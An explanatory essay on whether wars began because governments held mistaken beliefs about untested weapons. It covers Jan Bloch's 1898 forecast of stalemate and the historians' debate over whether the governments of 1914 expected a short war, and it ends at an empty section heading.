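# Wars begun on mistaken beliefs about untested military technology

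## When a belief about a weapon can be said to cause a war

Governments considering war have to estimate how their weapons will perform, but they have little evidence about new ones. Range trials and exercises provide some, while fighting an enemy who shoots back and adapts provides much better evidence, but only after the decision to go to war. Scholars of war have long suspected that some wars began because a government wrongly expected a new gun, aircraft or railway timetable to bring a fast victory, and then found itself in a long war or lost. This is hard to establish because states that go to war usually have other reasons too.

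An *untested weapon* is one that no state has yet used in war against an enemy able to respond to it, even if its owner has tried it in peacetime. *Doctrine* is the way a force is taught to fight, including how it combines its weapons. A government can understand a weapon correctly but misjudge its army's ability to use it. The military analyst Stephen Biddle argues that doctrine and tactics affect the outcome of battles far more than technological advantage does, according to a Hoover Institution essay on new technology and warfare.

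A *theory of quick victory* is a plan's account of why the enemy will give in within days, weeks or months. It has to explain both how the weapon will cause destruction and why that destruction will make the enemy surrender. The second part usually rests on a guess about the enemy's politics. *False optimism* is an estimate of one's chances in war that is higher than the evidence available at the time supports. The outcome of a war therefore does not by itself show whether the estimate was falsely optimistic.

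The *offense-defense balance* is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with defending, given the weapons and methods of the time. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon defines it using A, the value a state expects from attacking its neighbor, and D, the value it expects from defending against that neighbor's attack. Anything that raises A − D shifts the balance toward offense. Fearon warns against confusing this with one state's military advantage. Suppose only Germany knew how to use tanks in the 1930s, and would have defended with them as well as it attacked. Tanks would then have changed the balance of power between Germany and France but may have left the offense-defense balance unchanged.

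### O'Hanlon's argument

Michael O'Hanlon, an American defense analyst, gives a compact version of the argument in Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war*. It comes down to four premises:

1. A state acquires a new military capability, and believes it has done so before its adversary.
2. Its leaders believe that the capability gives them a rapid and fairly easy victory.
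3. They attack for that reason.
4. They are wrong.

O'Hanlon says this happens often and that the technology is one part of the leaders' confidence. He concedes that rapid victories sometimes happen and that some leaders start wars without expecting one. The third premise is the causal one, since the other three can all be true of a war that would have broken out anyway.

O'Hanlon's examples run from 1914 to 2022. Germany went to war in 1914 with fine railways, a strong arms industry and the Schlieffen Plan, which was meant to defeat France quickly and free the army to fight Russia. Hitler attacked the Soviet Union in 1941 after his success in France. The airpower theorists Giulio Douhet and Billy Mitchell expected bombing to terrorize populations into submission. In Korea, first the North Koreans and then the Americans were overconfident, and O'Hanlon is unsure whether the Chinese were too.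 The United States relied on helicopters and bombing in Vietnam and on precision strikes in Iraq in 2003. Vladimir Putin invaded Ukraine in 2022, perhaps expecting to repeat his easy seizure of Crimea in 2014.

These cases differ. O'Hanlon names no new technology for Korea, and he attributes the seizure of Crimea to speed and boldness, so the confidence Putin may have drawn from it was not confidence in a weapon. The bombing of British, German and Japanese cities took place in wars that had already begun.

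A belief about a weapon can play three roles. It can lead a government into a war that it would otherwise have avoided. It can shape how a government fights a war it has already chosen, as the bombing theories did. Such a belief may cause a great many deaths, but it does not start the war. Or it can lead a state to neglect a threat, because its leaders think their own forces make an attack hopeless. Before 1904, Russia's minister of war dismissed Japan's threats as bluff, and Japan attacked.

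Two other situations can be confused with mistaken belief. One is a deliberate gamble at known odds. Japan's leaders in 1941 saw some chance of beating the United States but were not confident of it. A government that thinks its chances are low but attacks anyway, because it expects to be weaker later, has not overrated its weapons. The other is surprise, where the enemy had something that no reasonable inquiry would have revealed.

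### A test, and an invented war to try it on

Distinguishing these possibilities requires knowing exactly what the decision-makers believed about the weapon, what evidence they had, and who doubted the belief at the time and why. It also requires asking whether the war would have happened anyway if the decision-makers had believed what the evidence supported.

The sociologist Michael Mann, in *Wars, Rulers, Rationality* (2023), concludes from a study of wars across many centuries that a handful of rulers and advisers have almost always made the initial decision to go to war. To show that a belief about a weapon caused a war, we therefore need evidence that these people held it. A cavalry officer's boast is weak evidence of this, and so is a confident speech to troops already leaving for the front.

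Suppose a state called Arland wants a border province held by its neighbor, Besk. Arland has a new guided rocket that has hit 27 of 30 targets on the test range. It plans to strand Besk's army by destroying Besk's bridges and fuel depots in two days, and expects Besk to give up the province within two weeks. The cabinet puts the chance of success at 80 percent. The chief engineer objects that nobody jammed the rockets on the range and that Besk can lay temporary bridges. A fair estimate on that evidence is 40 percent. Arland attacks, Besk jams the rockets, and the war lasts three years.

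Suppose the cabinet values the province at 100, expects the war to cost 30, and has an offer from Besk worth 20. With a chance of success *p*, war is worth 100*p* − 30, which beats the offer only if *p* is above 0.5. The cabinet's estimate of 0.8 is above that threshold and the engineer's estimate of 0.4 is below it, so the belief caused the war. An error about the odds causes a government to go to war only when the threshold falls between the estimate it held and the one the evidence supported.

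If the cabinet instead expects that accepting a compromise would bring it down, the peaceful option is worth −20 to it. War is then the better choice whenever *p* is above 0.1, so an estimate of 40 percent would have been more than enough. The rockets determined how Arland fought, but it would have gone to war without the mistaken belief about them. If the ministers had themselves estimated 40 percent and attacked, they would have been gambling. If Besk had built its jammers in complete secrecy, and the range trials had been a fair guide to everything else, 80 percent might have been a reasonable estimate and the failure a surprise.

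A mistaken belief about how long a war will last can be enough to cause it. If the cabinet had received the original offer of 20 but expected a year of fighting at a cost of 70, war would have beaten the offer only if *p* was above 0.9. The cabinet would then have stayed at peace, even though it believed it had an 80 percent chance of winning. Arland could therefore be right about who will win and still go to war by mistake, because it underestimates the war's length and cost.

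Besk may have had illusions too. If its ministers left the fuel depots unprotected because they trusted an air-defense system that had never been tested in a real attack, they neglected a threat, which made Arland's plan easier but did not give Arland its motive.

Real cabinets seldom write down numbers like these, so historians have to work from minutes, war plans, the terms a government rejected, and the timing of its decisions. The best evidence would be a cabinet that refused war, received the new weapon, and then chose war with little else changed, but such clear cases are rare.

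### The case for optimism as a cause

The historian Geoffrey Blainey set out the general theory in *The Causes of War* (1973). As a Hoover Institution review summarizes it, two states can settle even a serious dispute if they agree on which is stronger, because the weaker one gives way. War becomes likely when they disagree about this and both expect to win easily. The fighting then shows which is stronger, and peace returns once both accept the result. Blainey found that leaders across three centuries were typically optimistic when their wars began.

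But he scorned "miscalculation" as an explanation. At least one side has misjudged its power before every war, so pointing to the error afterwards only describes what happened. This is a problem for O'Hanlon's argument, whose fourth premise is such an error. An explanation has to show why the two sides' estimates diverged and also why they stayed apart, since a perfectly rational government would treat its enemy's willingness to fight as a warning that it had missed something.

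One answer is that a belief can cause a war when it rests on private information. A state with a secret ally, for example, has a reason for confidence that its opponent cannot see, and researchers have used secret alliances to statistically test Blainey's idea about mutual optimism. With other factors held constant, mutual optimism raised the likelihood of conflict from 2.7 to 4.3 percent, a large relative increase in a small risk, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War*. A secret or poorly understood weapon could plausibly have the same effect, but the test covered only alliances.

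In *Causes of War* (1999), Stephen Van Evera argues that false optimism about relative power is nearly, though not strictly, necessary for war. He surveyed thirty wars and found at least some of it before every major war since 1740. In his theory, such optimism leads eventual losers into wars they would otherwise have avoided, and it makes governments reckless in a crisis because they expect the other side to back down.

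Much of his evidence has nothing to do with new weapons. Before the war of 1846 a Mexican officer boasted that his cavalry could break American infantry with the lasso. A member of the Russian general staff said in 1904 that his side need only throw their caps at the Japanese. This is contempt for the enemy. Van Evera does list rapid military change among the causes of false optimism, next to secrecy, feigned weakness and nationalist myth, so new weapons have a place in his theory, but only as one source of error among several. (The psychology comes up again in "Why overconfidence in new weapons survives contrary evidence".)

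In *Innovation Mirage*, the Russian political scientist Igor Istomin (2022) tries to explain how new weapons lead to war. He argues that they make war more likely whatever their type, because they cause the two sides' estimates of their strength to diverge, encourage the hope that quality will make up for numbers, and create a fear that the advantage will soon disappear. His best example is France in 1870. The French had the Chassepot rifle, with twice the range of the Prussian gun, and an early form of machine gun. They also expected their railways to deploy the army before Prussia could mobilize its larger reserves, and they worried that Prussia would soon catch up. They underrated Prussia's new steel artillery, declared war, and lost.

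That answers the questions about belief and evidence fairly well, but it is less decisive on whether war would have come anyway, since France and Prussia were also in a bitter dispute over the Spanish throne. Istomin's wider pattern also has exceptions. Repeating rifles spread through Europe in the 1880s without a war between the great powers, and the Cold War brought many new weapons without a direct clash between the United States and the Soviet Union. Istomin replies that the danger comes from several innovations arriving together. He may be right, but he added that condition to fit the cases, which makes the theory harder to refute.

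### Lieber's objection

The political scientist Keir Lieber doubts that beliefs about technology have much effect on whether states go to war. *Grasping the Technological Peace* (2000) examines railroads, the revolution in artillery and small arms, the tank, and nuclear weapons. It concludes that technology can occasionally favor offense or defense, but that "perceptions of a technological balance have little effect on the likelihood of war." Lieber's *War and the Engineers* (2008) develops the argument at book length. He proposes instead what he calls technological opportunism, in which states pursue their political aims with whatever weapons are at hand. He has since applied a similar argument to 1914, the subject of "Did the governments of 1914 expect a short war?".

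The main complaint about Lieber's *War and the Engineers* concerns what it counts as technology. Damon Coletta, reviewing it in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, notes that Lieber separates equipment from organization and doctrine while Van Evera does not, so Lieber never addresses Van Evera's argument as Van Evera framed it. Lieber argues that equipment is easier to measure and that powerful armies quickly learn to use what they have. Coletta answers that some armies learn much sooner than others, and points to German experiments between the world wars.

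Fearon's history also gives Lieber some support. European wars between 1648 and 1789 were frequent, long and indecisive, which suggests that defenders had the advantage. Wars between 1815 and 1914 were rarer and tended to be short and decisive. If easy attack made war more likely, the later period should have had more wars. Fearon argues that when offense is strong, a ruler who goes to war risks losing his capital and his throne, so even greedy rulers hesitate.

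None of this quite refutes O'Hanlon. Lieber's main target is the belief that the technology of the day favors attackers in general, whereas O'Hanlon is concerned with a state's belief that it has an edge over its opponent. The French in 1870 needed only to think that their rifle was better, whatever they thought about attack and defense in general. Still, technological opportunism is a serious rival explanation for every case on O'Hanlon's list. A government that has already decided to fight will look for a plan, and the plan will feature its newest weapons. Its documents may then show great confidence in those weapons, even though that confidence came after the decision.

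### The wars missing from the list

O'Hanlon's cases are wars that went badly for the side that trusted its advantage. Wars that a new capability won quickly seldom appear on such lists. Prussia weighed the advantage of its railways when it considered war with Austria in 1866. It fought with a breech-loading rifle that it had officially adopted only eight years earlier, and it won in seven weeks. The first three premises may well hold in that case, but the fourth fails. Istomin cites a count by Dan Reiter and Allan Stam in which states that started wars between 1826 and 1982 won 56 and lost 30. Some of those wins may have been slow or brought heavy losses, but the figures do not suggest that attackers are usually wrong about the result.

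Wars that never happened are even harder to count. In the first half of the 1950s, American leaders seriously considered a pre-emptive strike on the Soviet Union while their nuclear advantage lasted, but did not launch one. Mistaken beliefs can also prevent wars, for instance when a government overrates its enemy's weapons and holds back. Van Evera thinks overrating the enemy is the usual peacetime error, and cites the American fears of a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. But he admits he did not measure optimism systematically in peacetime. He writes of the standard rules for choosing cases, including the rule that a theory of war needs cases of peace, "I have never found these rules useful, and my case studies break them all."

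Nobody can say how often confidence in a new weapon leads to war, or how often that confidence is misplaced, without counting the cases that stayed peaceful. A list of failures can still show that the error happens and how it works, but leaving out the quick wins hides one source of the error. O'Hanlon traces Hitler's confidence in 1941 to his victory in France and, more tentatively, Putin's in 2022 to his success in Crimea. Monica Duffy Toft, who studies American military interventions, calls clean victories "dangerous teachers" because they suggest that the next enemy will be as manageable as the last.

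## Jan Bloch's 1898 forecast of stalemate and how general staffs received it

European officers of the late nineteenth century took Germany's seven-month defeat of France in 1870-71 as their model of a successful war. In 1898 Jan Bloch, a Warsaw banker, published six volumes in Russian arguing that newer weapons had made such a victory impossible. In a war between the great powers, he wrote, neither army would be able to beat the other, and the societies behind them would eventually break down. Bloch thus published a good deal of evidence against hopes of a quick victory sixteen years before 1914, and officers in several countries read it.

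Bloch (1836-1902) came from a poor Jewish family and made his fortune in Russian railways. His interest in war grew partly out of the Russo-Turkish War of 1877-78 and his work on a committee preparing Warsaw for a siege, according to *Bloch, Jan Gotlib* (Janiak-Jasińska, 2017). The plans dismayed him because they dealt only with military matters and ignored how the inhabitants would eat or get out, according to his biographer Andrzej Żor, quoted in *The Great War* (Herrmann, 2016). Bloch read the military literature, questioned staff officers and paid for his own firing trials. His *Is War Now Impossible?* (1899) is an English abridgment of his last volume, prefaced by a long conversation with the journalist W. T. Stead.

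### From the rifle to famine

Bloch's argument starts with the rifle. Older bullets flew in a high curve and passed over most men between the shooter and the target, but the new small-bore rifles fired so flat that a bullet would hit anyone standing in its path for 660 yards. A magazine let the soldier fire several rounds without reloading, and lighter cartridges let him carry 170, compared with the 84 Russian infantry carried in 1877. With smokeless powder, he could aim without smoke blocking his view, and a hidden marksman no longer gave away his position when he fired.

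For artillery, Bloch relied on the French professor Langlois, who in 1891 judged each round five times as effective as in 1870 and the rate of fire at least twice as high. Bloch put the combined gain at twelve- to fifteenfold. The quick-firing guns then coming into production would at least double that gain.

A man firing from a trench exposes only his head and hands, about an eighth of his height, so Bloch put his risk at an eighth of the attacker's. French statisticians he cites reached the same ratio by estimating the attacker's losses during the advance. They calculated that an attacker had to start with eight times as many men as the trench held to reach it with equal numbers.

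The fourfold advantage for entrenched men that summaries often attribute to Bloch is not his figure. A ratio of about four to one does appear in two other places in his work. His index of rifles gives the French weapon of the 1890s a score of 433, against 100 for a German Mauser of 1871. In an example based on figures from the Russian general Skugarevski, 400 men attack 100 in a trench from 225 paces away, and the attack fails because only 74 reach it.

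The example also shows that the required ratio of attackers to defenders depends heavily on where the count of losses begins. The defenders hit 326 men. If their rate of fire fixes that loss however many men attack, a force of 426 would arrive with 100 left, so a ratio of a little over four to one would be enough from 225 paces. An eightfold requirement implies a longer approach under fire. Both calculations assume that the defenders can aim undisturbed. Bloch thought this reasonable because men advancing at a run shoot badly, and because evenly matched artilleries would destroy each other and leave the attacking infantry without support.

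Bloch estimated that Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy could mobilize about 5.1 million men, and France and Russia about 5.4 million. More than half of the German and French troops would be reservists, and few of their officers would ever have been under fire. He expected fortresses and field works to cover the frontiers, so that a beaten army would fall back a short way and dig in again. Commanders would attack in the old way until they learned from the slaughter to stop, and the war would become what Bloch called "a kind of stalemate".

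Bloch expected civilians to decide the war once the armies reached a stalemate. Soldiers could fight as they pleased, he told the journalist W. T. Stead, but "the ultimate decision is in the hands of famine". Keeping a soldier in the field cost about eight shillings a day, so ten million soldiers would cost £4 million a day, or £1,460 million a year. Bloch calculated that this was more than Europe had spent on all its wars from Waterloo to 1878. Governments would have to borrow in a falling market and then print money, which would push up the price of food. Germany's own wheat already fell 102 days short of a year's supply, and mobilization would take at least half of its able-bodied farm workers. Hunger would be worst in the industrial districts, where socialism was strongest.

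This is the sense in which he called a great war impossible "except at the price of suicide". Farrugia (2013), in *Failure of Imagination?*, argues that Bloch's readers turned this into a prediction that war would disappear, and notes that the English publishers had forced the misleading title on him. The text only partly supports this. Bloch conceded that nations might plunge into catastrophe anyway, and he warned in his preface that war could break out against the wishes of those who fight it. But he also told Stead that there would be no war in the future, since no nation willingly commits suicide. He seems to have believed that governments would hold back once they understood the consequences, and that an expert inquiry could make them understand.

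### The forecast against the war of 1914-18

| Bloch's forecast | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All armies dig in, and frontal attacks fail with huge losses | This describes the Western Front from late 1914 to early 1918; the Eastern Front moved much more | Right for the west |
| The magazine rifle dominates the battlefield | Artillery caused most casualties, and machine guns did much of what he expected of rifles | Wrong |
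| Opposing artilleries destroy each other | Gunners hid their batteries and kept firing for years | Wrong |
| A decision takes at least two years | The war lasted four years and three months | Right |
| Armies of millions lose their officers and turn into mobs | Officers died in great numbers, but armies replaced them and mostly held together | Mostly wrong |
| The wounded get practically no care | Many died between the lines, but medical services treated millions | Mostly wrong |
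| States cannot pay for the war | They taxed, borrowed and printed money, at the price of heavy inflation | Wrong, except on inflation |
| Famine decides the war | Hunger badly weakened Germany and Austria-Hungary, but the Allies were also winning on the battlefield in late 1918 | Half right |
| Revolution follows | The Russian, German and Austro-Hungarian monarchies fell | Right |

The fighting on the Somme in 1916 comes closest to Bloch's picture. In five months the British lost 420,000 men, the French 204,000 and the Germans 465,000, counting killed, wounded, missing and captured, according to Herrmann. The front moved only a few miles. But artillery did far more of the killing than Bloch had expected. He had not foreseen heavy guns firing indirectly, at targets their crews could not see. History Today's *The Man Who Predicted the Great War* suggests that this omission led many artillerymen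 to ignore his warnings, although it made little difference to his main prediction, because heavy guns also helped the defenders.

Bloch's mistake about the economy was more serious. He thought a modern economy was fragile because its parts depended on one another and on credit, and he underestimated what governments could do once they took control of it. They rationed food, directed labor, brought women into war work, and borrowed from their own citizens and from abroad. Bloch had expected industry and credit to collapse, but they kept the armies supplied for four years.

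Bloch also misjudged which countries were vulnerable. He thought Russia could stand a great war better than its neighbors because it exported grain, while Britain grew only enough grain for three months' bread a year. Britain got through the war without famine, but Russia collapsed first, in a revolution that began amid bread shortages in the capital. Sapper (2008), in *Overcoming War*, credits Bloch with predicting revolution in Russia. That is hard to reconcile with Bloch's telling Stead that Russia could stand a war better than its neighbors, although he added that a great war would put a tremendous strain on so backward a country.

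Even a correct estimate of the damage a war would do might not have kept governments at peace. Bloch compared war with a peace in which governments could spend their military budgets on schools. A government that expected peace to ruin it, like Arland's cabinet in the invented example, would have compared war with that ruin instead.

### How soldiers answered him

The Russian army received the book fairly well, at least by Bloch's account. The Tsar had the minister of war submit it to a council of experts, who found some mistakes but recommended it for all staff officers. The one strong disagreement was about the bayonet. General Dragomirov, a veteran, insisted that cold steel would always decide a battle in the end. Bloch replied that it had caused only one percent of German deaths in 1870-71, and he doubted that future combatants would get within a hundred yards of each other.

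According to the historian Roger Chickering, whom Farrugia cites, most German officers dismissed Bloch as a dilettante who made mistakes no experienced soldier would make. The military historian Hans Delbrück called the book uncritical and amateurish, but he agreed with some of it. Herrmann quotes him as writing that Germany's generals admitted they had no idea what a future battle would be like, and that professors at the war academies contradicted one another in their teaching.

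Bloch met his British critics at the Royal United Service Institution, an officers' forum in London, in June 1901. His paper was so long that the discussion took two further meetings. Britain was still fighting the Boers in South Africa, and some of his listeners had served there. According to History Today, he compared two battles of early 1900. The Boers had dug in at Paardeberg and suffered few losses in beating off an infantry assault. At Spion Kop, the British could not dig properly in the rocky ground and suffered about 1,500 casualties. He also said that four months of Boer shelling had killed or wounded no more than 250 people in the besieged town of Ladysmith.

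The best reply came from an artillery colonel, C. M. H. Downing. He said that the guns only had to keep down the defenders' fire while the infantry crossed the open ground, and did not need to hit the men in the trenches. This challenged the assumption behind Bloch's figures that the defenders could aim undisturbed. The chairman, Major General J. F. Maurice, likewise said that shutting men up "like rats in a hole" was about as good as killing them.

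Farrugia reports that Major General C. E. Webber raised a different objection, asking whether any European power would trust its safety to the common sense of its neighbors. This objection could hold even if Bloch was right about trenches, because a state that disarmed alone would still be in danger.

Other officers trusted in the spirit of the troops. Colonel F. J. Graves, a cavalryman, protested that war was not just a matter of ballistics. Robert Baden-Powell, who founded the Boy Scouts after returning from South Africa, said the motto "Be Prepared" meant being ready to die for one's country, so that a man could charge without caring whether he was killed. According to History Today, the British army responded to modern firepower partly by training troops for the last few hundred yards of an attack.

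This answer to Bloch was more reasonable than it sounds now, because his own case depended partly on morale. He thought modern city dwellers were too nervous to endure a long war, and soldiers could reply that discipline would overcome this. The First World War showed he had underestimated how much conscripts would endure. They kept attacking for years, but courage did not get them through machine-gun fire that the artillery had failed to suppress.

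### Lessons from South Africa and Manchuria

The Spectator reviewed Bloch's book on November 11, 1899, a month into the Boer War. It accepted that a bloody stalemate was the most likely result of a great European war. But it invited readers to compare his theory of attack with Glencoe, Elandslaagte and Rietfontein, early battles in which British troops had taken the offensive with some success, and said he had underrated night attacks. A month later, at Magersfontein, a Scottish brigade marched up to the Boer position in the dark and was still in close order in front of hidden trenches when dawn broke.

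Both sides of the debate found evidence in the rest of the war. The assault at Paardeberg failed, but the British had surrounded the Boers, who later surrendered. Cavalry under John French rode around the Boer lines and relieved Kimberley. Bloch answered that continuous fortifications would block such a ride in Europe.

The British army did change its training, and Jones (2021), in *Boer War to World War Tactics and Training in the British Army*, credits the reforms with skills that proved valuable in 1914. The cavalry received a longer-range rifle and learned to fight on foot. Badsey (2007) argues that the usual picture of senior cavalry officers as reactionaries rests on a partisan reading of the Boer War. Some did fit that picture, such as Brigadier General Edward Bethune, who declared "a predilection for the lance" at a 1906 meeting on the future of cavalry.

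The war between Russia and Japan in 1904-05 was a closer test, since both sides had modern rifles, artillery and machine guns, and both dug trenches. Japan took the offensive and won. Captain E. Nash wrote in the *Journal of the Royal Artillery* in 1906 that many people had called frontal attacks impossible after the war in South Africa, but that in Manchuria "the offensive has always succeeded". Ian Hamilton, a British general who observed the war from the Japanese side, was impressed by the role of heavy guns and urged the use of something more powerful than the ordinary field gun.

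Nash's claim was true of the campaigns but not of the individual assaults. Several attacks on the Russian fortress of Port Arthur failed, and the siege left nearly 60,000 Japanese soldiers killed or wounded. Writing after 1918, with the hindsight of the First World War, the military writer Basil Liddell Hart cited the Russo-Japanese War as proof that Bloch had been right, since it had shown the power of machine guns and the hopelessness of frontal attacks.

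Prewar British regulations fell between these readings. They warned that a frontal assault on a prepared position was unlikely to succeed and told commanders to seek a decisive result on the flanks, as the historian Chris Bellamy, cited in History Today, notes. The army had therefore accepted much of Bloch's argument about frontal attacks, but it had no good answer to his further point that a European front might have no flanks.

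### Were the staffs neglecting evidence?

Staff officers studied the tactics of both wars closely, argued about them in print, and changed their weapons and training, so "neglect" is too strong a word for their response on tactics. They had to find a way to attack in case their government ordered it, and they treated Bloch's deadly zone as a problem to solve with more guns and better infantry. An officer who concluded that the problem had no solution would have been of little use to the ministers who employed him.

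That task also biased their reading of battles. They could treat a successful attack as evidence of what was possible and always blame a failed one on too few guns or poor training, so no battle had to count against the offensive. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *The forgotten lessons of First World War strategy*, Douglas Haig, who commanded the British army in France, said the war had confirmed the principles of the 1909 regulations, which he had helped to write. Perhaps those principles were too general for any war to contradict, in which case they had been little help in judging whether a particular attack would work.

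Bloch could recall only one recent attempt by a European government to work out what a modern war would do to its economy. Burdeau, a French minister, had appointed a committee of economists to study how the population would get bread in wartime. The military authorities objected, and the government suspended the inquiry indefinitely. The story comes from Bloch, who was arguing a case. If it is accurate, the army stopped evidence from being collected, which is harder to excuse than misinterpreting a battle.

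In 1905, a fair reader would have judged each of Bloch's claims separately, because the war in Manchuria differed from the one he had described. It involved hundreds of thousands of men instead of millions, the armies had open flanks, and neither state was fighting for its existence.

To test Bloch's claim about trenches, a staff could have listed every attack on an entrenched position since 1899, including the failures, and recorded the numbers on each side, the supporting artillery, the losses, and whether the attacker could get around the flank. The eightfold ratio would have failed at once as a general rule for winning battles, because Japan won at Liaoyang and Mukden without outnumbering the Russians. But in both battles the threat to their flank or rear did much to make the Russians retreat, so Bloch's doubts about purely frontal attacks would have held up much better.

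The Russo-Japanese War also gave some support to Bloch's claim that battles would no longer be decisive. Mukden lasted about three weeks, and the beaten Russian army escaped to fight again. The war was weaker evidence about how long states could keep fighting. Russia had a revolution in 1905 and Japan was running short of money, which looks like Bloch's forecast on a small scale. But both governments had borrowed heavily from foreign lenders, many of whom would be at war themselves in a general European conflict.

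Two further studies were possible in 1905. One was the inquiry that Burdeau had begun, and the other was a war game in which the umpires gave the defender a continuous front and the attacker had to show how his plan would still win.

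## Did the governments of 1914 expect a short war?

O'Hanlon lists Germany in 1914 first among states that trusted a new capability to win quickly. Most scholars in the 1970s and 1980s would have agreed that it belonged on the list. Historians have since found that some senior German officers privately feared a war lasting years, and many now doubt that any of the governments of 1914 counted on a short one.

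A *short-war belief* is the expectation that one side will win a coming war within months. A general may hope for a short war while expecting a long one. He may also draw up a plan that works only if the war is short, because he thinks his country would lose a long one. Suppose he sets a three-month timetable and promises a quick victory in his speeches, but gives his plan a 30 percent chance of beating the enemy in that time and a 70 percent chance of leading to years of fighting. He does not hold the short-war belief, and if he has the odds right, he is gambling if he recommends war.

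Plans and speeches are therefore weak evidence of what a general expected. Preparations that would be useless in a short war are better evidence, especially if they made a quick victory harder.

### The cult of the offensive

The historian L. L. Farrar popularized the phrase "short-war illusion" in a 1972 article on German strategy. In 1984 Van Evera and another political scientist, Jack Snyder, suggested why such an illusion would be dangerous. In *The Cult of the Offensive*, Van Evera (1984) argued that rifles, machine guns, barbed wire and railways had given defenders a large advantage by 1914. Europeans nevertheless believed that attackers had the advantage and that wars would be short. He considered this belief a principal cause of the war.

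Many people predicted a short war. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, spoke of a "brief storm". The French deputy Émile Driant wrote in 1912 that the first great battle would decide the whole war. In July 1914 the Bavarian ambassador in Berlin reported that the General Staff, which planned Germany's campaigns, expected to beat France in four weeks.

Ferdinand Foch, who later commanded the Allied armies, offered a proof that faster-firing guns helped the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. At ten shots a minute, they fire 10,000 more. But the ratio is still two to one, and Foch left out the protection a trench gives the defenders.

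The belief is dangerous because it makes governments afraid to wait. Suppose Arland and Besk, the two states in the earlier example, can each mobilize 100 battalions. If either secretly started a day early, it could attack with 100 while the other had only 80 ready. That lead is too small to matter if an attacker needs three times the defender's numbers, and both governments can give their diplomats time to talk. But if an attacker needs only a fifth more, the lead is enough to win the war. Each government then has a reason to mobilize on a rumor, and knows that the other does too.

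A government starts a *preemptive* war to get ahead of an enemy's expected move, and a *preventive* war because it expects to be weaker in a few years. The belief that attacking is easy encourages preventive war too, since modest growth in the enemy's army then looks like a mortal threat. Van Evera added that governments with this belief seek more territory, bluff more boldly and keep more secrets.

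The crisis of July 1914, which followed the murder of the Austrian heir in Sarajevo, provides good evidence that leaders feared delay. The French commander, Joseph Joffre, warned the cabinet that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for every day it delayed calling up reservists. On July 30 the chief of the German General Staff, Helmuth von Moltke, urged Austria to mobilize because "every hour of delay makes the situation worse". These warnings show that both men thought a day's lead mattered, but not that either expected to win within months, since lost ground would matter in a long war too.

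### What officers feared in private

Moltke's uncle, the elder Helmuth von Moltke, had commanded the armies that beat France in 1870. In 1890 he told the German parliament that the next war might last seven years, or thirty. According to a 2021 summary of Lieber's work on 1914, the elder Moltke reasoned that railways would now let every country deploy as quickly as Prussia once had, and thought it very unlikely that anyone would repeat his victory.

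*The Ambivalence of Learning*, from the Hamburg Institute for Social Research, notes that the younger Moltke thought a short war unlikely. Oliver Stein writes in *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions* that Moltke eventually became convinced the war would be long even if the attack on France went ahead. Colmar von der Goltz and Wilhelm von Blume, two of Germany's leading military writers, also expected a long war.

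The historian Stig Förster uncovered much of this evidence. He subtitled his study of the General Staff and the short-war illusion, *Der deutsche Generalstab und die Illusion des kurzen Krieges* (1995), a critique of a myth. Holger Herwig reached similar conclusions in *Germany and the short-war illusion* (2002).

The officers who feared a long war also pressed for war, which makes their advice harder to understand. Förster argues that the army owed its high place in German society to its claim that it could deliver victories, and that officers would have put that place at risk by admitting they no longer could.

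Fear of Russia was another motive. According to notes by the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, reproduced by the German civic education agency LZT Thüringen, Moltke told him a few months before the war that Germany was still more or less a match for its enemies. Moltke recommended a preventive war while that remained true, and suggested that Jagow direct German policy toward bringing one about soon. Mombauer, in *Helmuth von Moltke and the Origins of the First World War*, likewise concludes that German decision-makers consciously risked war because they thought their position was getting worse. Moltke's estimate of Germany's strength was modest for a man recommending war, which suggests a gamble more than false optimism.

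Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, used this research to challenge the whole older account. He argued that German leaders provoked the war to dominate Europe, knowing that it would almost certainly be long and bloody. In his view, they understood modern war, had no bold plan for a quick victory, and were not driven to attack by fear that their enemies would move first.

Good evidence supports Lieber's account of what the senior officers knew about modern war, but his "almost certainly" is stronger than most of the evidence allows. An officer who warned that failure in the first campaign would lead to years of attrition could still have thought success fairly likely. Moltke's advice to Jagow also points to fear of decline at least as much as to a plan for dominating Europe.

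David Morgan-Owen extended this revised view to the other powers in *Imagined War* (2025), an article in the International Encyclopedia of the First World War. He found no consensus among military or political leaders on any side that the war would be short. Joffre attacked in 1914 to hold German troops in the west while Russia advanced in the east, and did not expect his opening battles to decide the war. Russian planners wanted a quick success against Austria-Hungary but tended to assume that both Russia and Germany could sustain a long war.

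Some people in France and Russia, however, expected that Britain, once it joined in, would end the war within four months by using a blockade to cut Germany off from overseas trade. Their belief in a short war had little to do with any faith in attacking.

The phrase "over by Christmas" is poor evidence of what the British government thought. Morgan-Owen traces it to recruiting after war broke out, when people used it to reproach men who had not yet enlisted. The Kaiser's promise to departing troops that they would be home before the leaves fell is no better as evidence of what the German government expected.

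### A defense of the older account

Snyder answered Lieber in *Correspondence* (2008), and the older account has survived in a changed form. According to The Strategy Bridge's *A Re-Examination of the Schlieffen Plan*, Snyder's later list of causes includes the General Staff's attachment to the offensive and a mixture of pessimism about winning a later war and optimism about winning an immediate one. An officer could dread a long war in 1917, hope for a shorter one in 1914, and conclude that 1914 was the time to fight.

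Snyder has also asked why all the great powers thought 1914 a favorable year for war. They could hardly all have been right if all that mattered was which side was gaining strength. According to SIWPS's *Jack Snyder in International Security on the Origins of World War I*, he answers that each power's worries about its allies and its domestic politics shaped its calculation. This makes military doctrine one cause among several, a weaker claim than Van Evera made in 1984.

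Officers who knew about modern firepower still believed in attack. Van Evera had already noted that some German planners understood how strong defenders would be on the battlefield. The retired general Friedrich von Bernhardi, for example, accepted that defense was the stronger form of fighting but insisted that the attacker had the advantage in the war as a whole. To refute this part of Van Evera's argument, records would have to show that officers doubted the attack would succeed, not just that they predicted terrible losses.

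Michael Howard, a historian of war, probably best explains why generals who feared a long war planned for a short one. In *The Great War: Mystery or Error?*, he writes that they knew about the new firepower and thought no economy could support a long war. They concluded that the war would have to be short, and that they could keep it short only by attacking. But being unable to win a long war did not mean that they could win a short one, and Germany might have been unable to win either.

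### What the preparations show

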